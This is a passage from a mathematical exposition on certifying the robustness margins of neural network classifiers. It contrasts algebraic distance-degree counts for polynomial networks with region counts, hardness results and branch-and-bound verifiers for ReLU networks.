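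One point favours the ED degree as a broader measure. For wide networks with one hidden layer, it grows linearly with the number of inputs at degree 2 and exponentially from degree 3. The Euclidean margin problem also changes from polynomial-time to NP-hard at degree 3. The proof of hardness comes from the clique reduction, not the count, but the count and the hardness could still be related for typical trained networks.

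An experiment could test whether the ED degree also predicts how long branch and bound takes. For networks with four inputs and two hidden layers with squared activations, the first of width 4, the ED degree rises from 16 to 160 as the second layer widens from one unit to four, while the degree of the boundary stays at 4. If branch and bound took longer on the wider networks, even after accounting for curvature and margin, the ED degree would predict more than the computation needed to list critical points.

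## ReLU networks: why the count does not carry over

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Each piece has ED degree 1, the lowest possible value, yet computing margins is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The number of pieces can be enormous, and the nearest boundary point may lie where pieces meet, in which case it cannot be found from any single piece alone.

### Flat pieces

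A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b). It is active on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and inactive on the other. A *linear region* is a set of inputs for which the same units are active. Inside one region, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the score difference has the form B(x) = a·x + c. The boundary there is the part of the hyperplane a·x + c = 0 that lies in the region.

Alexandr and colleagues discuss ReLU networks in an appendix. A verifier can still ignore the classes that are not tied, because the proof needs only continuous scores. On a single region, the only critical point is the foot of the perpendicular from the input to a hyperplane. No other critical point exists for it to merge with, so there is no ED discriminant. Alexandr and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on the number of regions and on how the pieces fit together.

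For one hidden layer with h units and n inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n)

where C(h, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of h. To see why, add the units' hyperplanes one at a time. The existing hyperplanes divide a new one into regions of dimension n − 1, and each of these cuts one existing region in two. Hyperplanes in general position attain the bound. Four lines in the plane, for example, make at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions.

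The maximum number of regions in a ReLU network keeps growing with width, while the ED degree of a cubic network with ten inputs stays at 3,069 once there are ten or more hidden units. With ten inputs, a ReLU network has up to 616,666 regions with 20 hidden units and up to 2.7 × 10²³ with 1,000.

### A diamond

Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), a network with four ReLU units can have the score difference

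B(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 1

Its boundary is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The units' four lines coincide in pairs, so they divide the plane into only four regions, the quadrants. Each quadrant contains one side of the diamond.

A verifier that imitates the method for polynomial networks would drop a perpendicular from the input to each of the four lines that contain the diamond's sides, then keep only the feet that lie on the diamond.

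| Input | Feet on the diamond | Nearest points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | (±0.5, ±0.5) | 0.707 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 4 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.495 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 1) | 2 |

For the input (0, 3), the feet are (−1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and each lies outside the quadrant that contains its side of the diamond. The nearest boundary point is the corner (0, 1), where B has no gradient. A verifier that discards the four feet and checks no other points finds no candidate and certifies every radius. Keeping all four feet would be safe but imprecise. The diamond lies on the four lines, so the distance to the nearest line, here 1.41, never exceeds the margin.

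Unlike the cusps of polynomial boundaries, corners are not a rare exception. The corner (0, 1) is the nearest boundary point for every input in the infinite wedge y ≥ 1 + |x|. Outside the diamond, the inputs whose nearest point is in the interior of a side form four strips of width √2, and the wedges at the four corners fill the rest of the plane.

The four lines together form an algebraic curve of degree 4 with ED degree 4. The ED degree correctly counts the feet of perpendiculars to the lines, but it does not bound the number of candidates for the nearest point, because the four corners are candidates as well as the four sides. The same construction with n inputs, |x₁| + … + |x_n| = 1, has 2ⁿ flat pieces and 3ⁿ − 1 faces of all dimensions. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 pieces and 59,048 faces.

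Even so, this boundary's nearest points are easy to compute. For an input outside it, we subtract the same number τ from the absolute value of every coordinate, replace negative results by zero, and restore the signs, choosing τ so that the resulting absolute values add up to 1. For example, the input (0, 3) gives τ = 2 and the nearest point (0, 1). So the number of regions, like the ED degree, is not a lower bound on the difficulty of computing nearest points.

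Alexandr and colleagues suggest that the walls between regions play the role of the ED discriminant. In the diamond, the number of feet changes when the input crosses one of the lines x + y = ±1 and x − y = ±1, which extend its sides. When an input inside the diamond crosses an axis, its nearest point jumps from one side to another. The axes are the walls between regions, but the jump happens there only because the diamond is symmetric. If the network used 2·max(0, −x) instead of max(0, −x), the nearest point would switch between the two upper sides at inputs to the right of the wall x = 0.

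### Searching region by region

A verifier can handle the corners by minimising, in each region, the distance to u over the boundary points in that region, including those on its walls. This is a convex problem with linear constraints, and its solution can be a corner. For u = (0, 3), the upper right quadrant gives (0, 1).

The simplest search stays in the region that contains the input. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) does this in the maximum norm and, to save time, considers only the class with the second-highest score. The distance to any point it finds is an upper bound on the margin, but the margin may be smaller because a nearer boundary point may lie in another region.

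*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a condition under which one region is enough to determine the margin. The region's boundary hyperplane must be at least as close to the input as the region's nearest wall. The point on the hyperplane nearest the input then lies in the region, and every point outside the region is at least as far away, so the distance to the hyperplane is the margin. For (0.45, 0.45), the side of the diamond is 0.071 away and the walls are 0.45 away, so the margin is 0.071. For (0.2, 0.1), the side is 0.495 away but a wall is only 0.1 away, so the test proves only that the margin is at least 0.1. The condition holds for about 41% of the area inside the diamond.

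To settle the remaining inputs, a search can move outwards from the input:

1. Find the nearest boundary point in the input's own region and record its distance.
2. Visit other regions in order of their distance from the input, and lower the record whenever one contains a closer boundary point.
3. Stop when the next region is farther away than the record.

The other three quadrants are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.224 away from (0.2, 0.1). All are closer than the search's first answer of 0.495, so it has to check every quadrant to confirm that answer. For (0, 3), the search finds a distance of 2 in the two upper quadrants and skips the lower ones because they are 3 away.

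Solving the problem in every region always terminates because there are finitely many, but a network for images has far too many to search them all. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) solves it in only a small number of regions, chosen by combining random exploration with local search. This produces an adversarial example but does not certify that no closer one exists.

*Mixed-integer programming* avoids listing the regions explicitly. Suppose that the value s entering a ReLU unit always lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. A variable a that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the unit is active, and the output z satisfies

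z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ Ua, z ≤ s − L(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give z = s. If a = 0, the first and third give z = 0. These constraints describe the network exactly, and a solver can minimise the size of the change to the input subject to them. With h units there are 2^h settings of the binary variables, but the solver rules out large groups of them at once.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this method to compute exact margins in the maximum norm, taking the smallest over all rival classes. Any radius below the margin gives a test case known to be robust. These cases test whether a verifier certifies robust inputs, so they complement benchmarks with planted adversarial examples, which detect only false certificates.

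### Replacing ReLU by a polynomial

We can also approximate the ReLU network by a polynomial network and apply the theory of ED degrees to that. Suppose the score difference P of the polynomial network differs from B by at most η on a ball around the input. If P is greater than η everywhere in the ball, then B is positive there, so the certificate also holds for the ReLU network. To check this, a verifier computes the distance from the input to the surface P = η. This equation differs from P = 0 only in the output bias.

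The diamond is a favourable case. On the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomial t² + 1/8 differs from |t| by at most 1/8. For inputs inside the diamond, it turns the score difference 1 − |x| − |y| into

P(x, y) = 3/4 − x² − y²

with η = 1/4. The surface P = 1/4 is a circle of radius 0.707 around the origin. For the input (0, 0), the certified radius is therefore 0.707, which is exactly the true margin. For (0.2, 0.1), the certified radius is 0.483, just below the true margin of 0.495.

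The counts differ even though the distances agree closely. When the input is (0, 0), every point of the circle is critical, while the diamond has four nearest points. Approximations of higher degree N come closer to the diamond, but their ED degree typically grows like N². Since the diamond has only four sides and four corners, the count does not converge to any property of the ReLU network.

The cost also rises quickly with the accuracy. By a result of Sergei Bernstein from 1914, the best polynomial of degree N approximates |t| on [−1, 1] with an error of about 0.28/N. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, the error for ReLU is half that. An error of 0.01 therefore requires degree 14 or so. With ten inputs and at least ten hidden units, the generic formula then gives an ED degree of

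14 · (1 + 13 + 13² + … + 13⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹

That is for an error of 0.01 in each unit. The error in the score difference can be as large as the sum of the units' errors, weighted by the difference between each unit's two output weights. With 100 hidden units and weight differences of 1, an overall error of 0.01 requires degree 1,400, and the ED degree is about 3 × 10³¹. The ReLU network has at most 1.9 × 10¹³ regions, so the polynomial replacement makes the count worse. In deep networks, the degrees multiply from layer to layer, and later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones.

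Replacing ReLU with a quadratic activation avoids the large count, because the S-procedure finds the margin of a quadratic network with one hidden layer in polynomial time. The replacement has an error of 1/16 per unit on [−1, 1], so it can certify only inputs whose predicted class scores far above the others.

The inequality also applies in the other direction, which matters for encrypted inference, where a polynomial network replaces the ReLU network. If the ReLU network's score difference exceeds η throughout a ball, the polynomial network predicts the same class there. Both directions require every input to a unit to stay within the interval where the approximation holds.

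### Hardness with one hidden layer

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs needed many outputs or many layers.

Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights w_ij. The network has one input x_i for each vertex and computes

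φ(x) = the sum of w_ij |x_i − x_j| over all edges

with two ReLU units per edge. If the inputs are 1 for the vertices in some set S and 0 for the others, φ(x) is the total weight of the edges between S and the rest of the graph. Now take any other input and sort its coordinates by size. Apart from a constant added to all coordinates, which does not affect φ, the input is a sum of such 0–1 vectors with non-negative coefficients. On inputs with the same order φ is linear, so it can be positive somewhere only if it is positive for some set S. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete.

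The construction implies that deciding whether the margin is finite is NP-complete in any norm. Let the score difference be 1 − φ(x) and the input be 0. If no set S has positive weight, φ is never positive and there are no adversarial examples at any distance. If some S does, a large enough multiple of its 0–1 vector is an adversarial example. In Euclidean distance, computing the margin is therefore harder in the worst case for one hidden layer of ReLU units than for one hidden layer of squares, even though the ReLU network's boundary has flat pieces.

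The problem remains mostly hard even with a small number of inputs. A network with n inputs and s hidden layers of at most h units has at most on the order of h^(sn) regions, so a verifier can list them all in polynomial time if n and s are fixed. But the exponent grows with n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any fixed depth, every algorithm needs an exponent at least proportional to n. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

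By contrast, in a polynomial network with one hidden layer, adding hidden units beyond the number of inputs makes the equations more work to write down but does not raise the ED degree.

Depth can make even a single input difficult. Let

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

On the interval from 0 to 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it s times takes s hidden layers of two units each and gives a sawtooth with 2^s linear pieces, each of which crosses the height 1/2 once. With 20 layers, the boundary has more than a million points. The nearest one is easy to find in this example because the pattern is regular. But Froese and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network with one input and unlimited depth ever has a positive output is NP-hard.

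### What current verifiers can do

The strongest verifiers use branch and bound instead of listing regions. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), replaces each ReLU unit with linear upper and lower bounds and passes these through the network.

For the diamond and the input (0, 3), suppose each coordinate can change by at most δ, with δ < 3. The units for y cannot switch, so B = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + y − 1. For any slopes α and α′ between 0 and 1, max(0, x) is at least αx and max(0, −x) is at least −α′x. This gives

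B ≥ (α − α′)x + y − 1 ≥ 2 − δ − |α − α′|δ

The bound is positive for δ below 1 with slopes 1 and 0, and for δ below 2 with equal slopes. The exact margin in the maximum norm is 2. α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes by gradient ascent. If the best bound is still not positive, the verifier picks a unit and treats its active and inactive cases separately.

A single bound can cover many regions. For example, a network with score difference 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_n| has 2ⁿ regions. Within maximum-norm distance δ of the input 0, the linear upper bounds give |x_i| ≤ δ for every coordinate, so the score difference is at least 1 − nδ. This proves the exact maximum-norm margin of 1/n without splitting the problem into cases.

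The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

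| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles as networks) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
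| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The homotopy verifier for polynomial networks, by comparison, worked with eight inputs. But it computes a Euclidean margin, while verifiers in the competition check whether a property holds on a given set, often a box around an image. In some of the VGGNet16 instances, also, only one pixel changes.

The SAT ReLU benchmark connects these results with the hardness proofs. Each instance encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables as a network with one hidden layer. One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rules out inputs that are not 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 instances, so not every instance of this size is difficult, even though the problem is NP-hard in general.

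The last row of the table shows the limit of current methods. Its six networks were trained with methods designed to make certificates possible. In a larger test on the same networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The benchmark deliberately includes many of the slow cases.

A verifier that reports many proofs is not necessarily reliable. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof. Across the regular track, the judges counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one of α,β-CROWN's and 94 of those from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

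Another benchmark shows that difficulty does not depend on the decision boundary alone. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. One way to do this uses the identity

s = max(0, s − c) − max(0, c − s) + c

If a unit is always active, its output is s, and a verifier can treat it as linear. The right side computes the same value with two units that switch at s = c, so the verifier may need to split two more units. The number of activation patterns can therefore increase while the classifier, its boundary and its margin stay the same. By contrast, the ED degree of a polynomial network's boundary does not depend on how the network is written.

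### Other norms

The ED degree belongs to Euclidean distance, but many tests instead limit the change in each coordinate. Algebraic counting extends most directly to the p-norm when p is an even whole number. The *p-norm distance degree* is the number of complex critical points of

(x₁ − u₁)^p + … + (x_n − u_n)^p

on the boundary for a generic input u. For p = 2, it is the ED degree.

For a hyperplane a·x + c = 0, the critical equations make (x_i − u_i)^(p−1) proportional to a_i. For each of the other n − 1 coordinates, the ratio of x_i − u_i to x_1 − u_1 therefore has p − 1 possible complex values, which gives (p − 1)^(n−1) critical points. With ten inputs and p = 4, a single flat piece has 19,683 critical points, compared with one when p = 2. But p − 1 is odd, so each ratio has exactly one real value and only one critical point is real. A formula gives that point directly, so the large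 count does not indicate a difficult problem.

For a generic hypersurface of degree d, the same method of counting directions at infinity as for the ED degree gives

d · ((p − 1)^(n−1) + (p − 1)^(n−2)(d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1))

The p-norm distance to a generic cubic in ten variables has 3,069 critical points for p = 2 and 174,075 for p = 4. As p grows, the p-norm approaches the maximum norm, but the count increases without limit, so this method gives no degree for the maximum norm.

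A cube that grows around the input shows what happens in that norm. The margin is half the cube's side length when it first touches the boundary. If the boundary is a single hyperplane, a corner of the cube touches it, at the distance

|a·u + c| / (|a₁| + … + |a_n|)

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, finding the nearest adversarial example is a linear program under the maximum norm and a convex quadratic program under Euclidean distance. Both are easy to solve, so the choice of norm matters less for a region-by-region search than for quadratic networks, where the maximum norm makes the problem NP-hard.

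The margin and the nearest points still depend on the choice of distance. From the centre of the diamond, the margin is 0.707 in Euclidean distance and 0.5 in the maximum norm, with the same four nearest points. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, all points on the diamond are nearest, at distance 1. If it is the number of coordinates that change, the margin is 1, because changing x alone to 1 reaches the boundary.

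*FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against attacks that change a limited number of coordinates by any allowed amount. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so testing them one by one would be slow. The algorithm instead applies branch and bound to groups of sets, using a closed-form lower bound on the score difference for each group. The number of changed coordinates is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so there are no critical equations whose solutions could be counted.

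### Polynomial splines

A spline is a function made of polynomial pieces that join continuously. Networks with spline activations have curved pieces, like polynomial networks, and many regions, like ReLU networks. Alexandr and colleagues suggest studying these networks next.

For example, a network with two hidden units and the activation max(0, t)² can have the score difference

B(x, y) = max(0, x/2)² + max(0, y)² − 1

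The boundary is different in each quadrant:

- For x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, it is a quarter of the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1.
- For x < 0 and y ≥ 0, it is the half-line y = 1.
- For x ≥ 0 and y < 0, it is the half-line x = 2.
- For x < 0 and y < 0, there is no boundary, because B = −1.

The ellipse has ED degree 4. The equations for the two half-lines, y² = 1 and x²/4 = 1, each describe a pair of parallel lines with ED degree 2. A verifier must therefore find at most eight critical points and then check which of them lie in the correct quadrant.

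For the input (1.2, 0), the four critical points of the ellipse are (1.6, 0.6), (1.6, −0.6), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). On the full ellipse, the first two tie for nearest at a distance of 0.721. The check against the regions removes (1.6, −0.6), because the spline boundary below the x-axis is the line x = 2 instead of the ellipse. The nearest point on that line is 0.8 away, so (1.6, 0.6) is the only nearest point on the spline boundary.

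This boundary has no corners, because max(0, t)² has a continuous derivative. The nearest point therefore satisfies the critical equations of the region it lies in, or the equations of both neighbouring regions if it lies on a wall. With a spline that has a kink, such as ReLU, the nearest point can lie on a wall without satisfying either region's equations. A verifier must therefore also solve a nearest-point problem on every wall and every intersection of walls, each with its own ED degree.

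In the worst case, the number of critical points is the number of regions times the ED degree of each. With ten inputs, 20 hidden units and the activation max(0, t)³, there are up to 616,666 regions, each with an ED degree of at most 3,069, which gives at most about 1.9 billion critical points. The true number is lower, because inactive units drop out of the equations. A region where only five units are active generically has an ED degree of 93.
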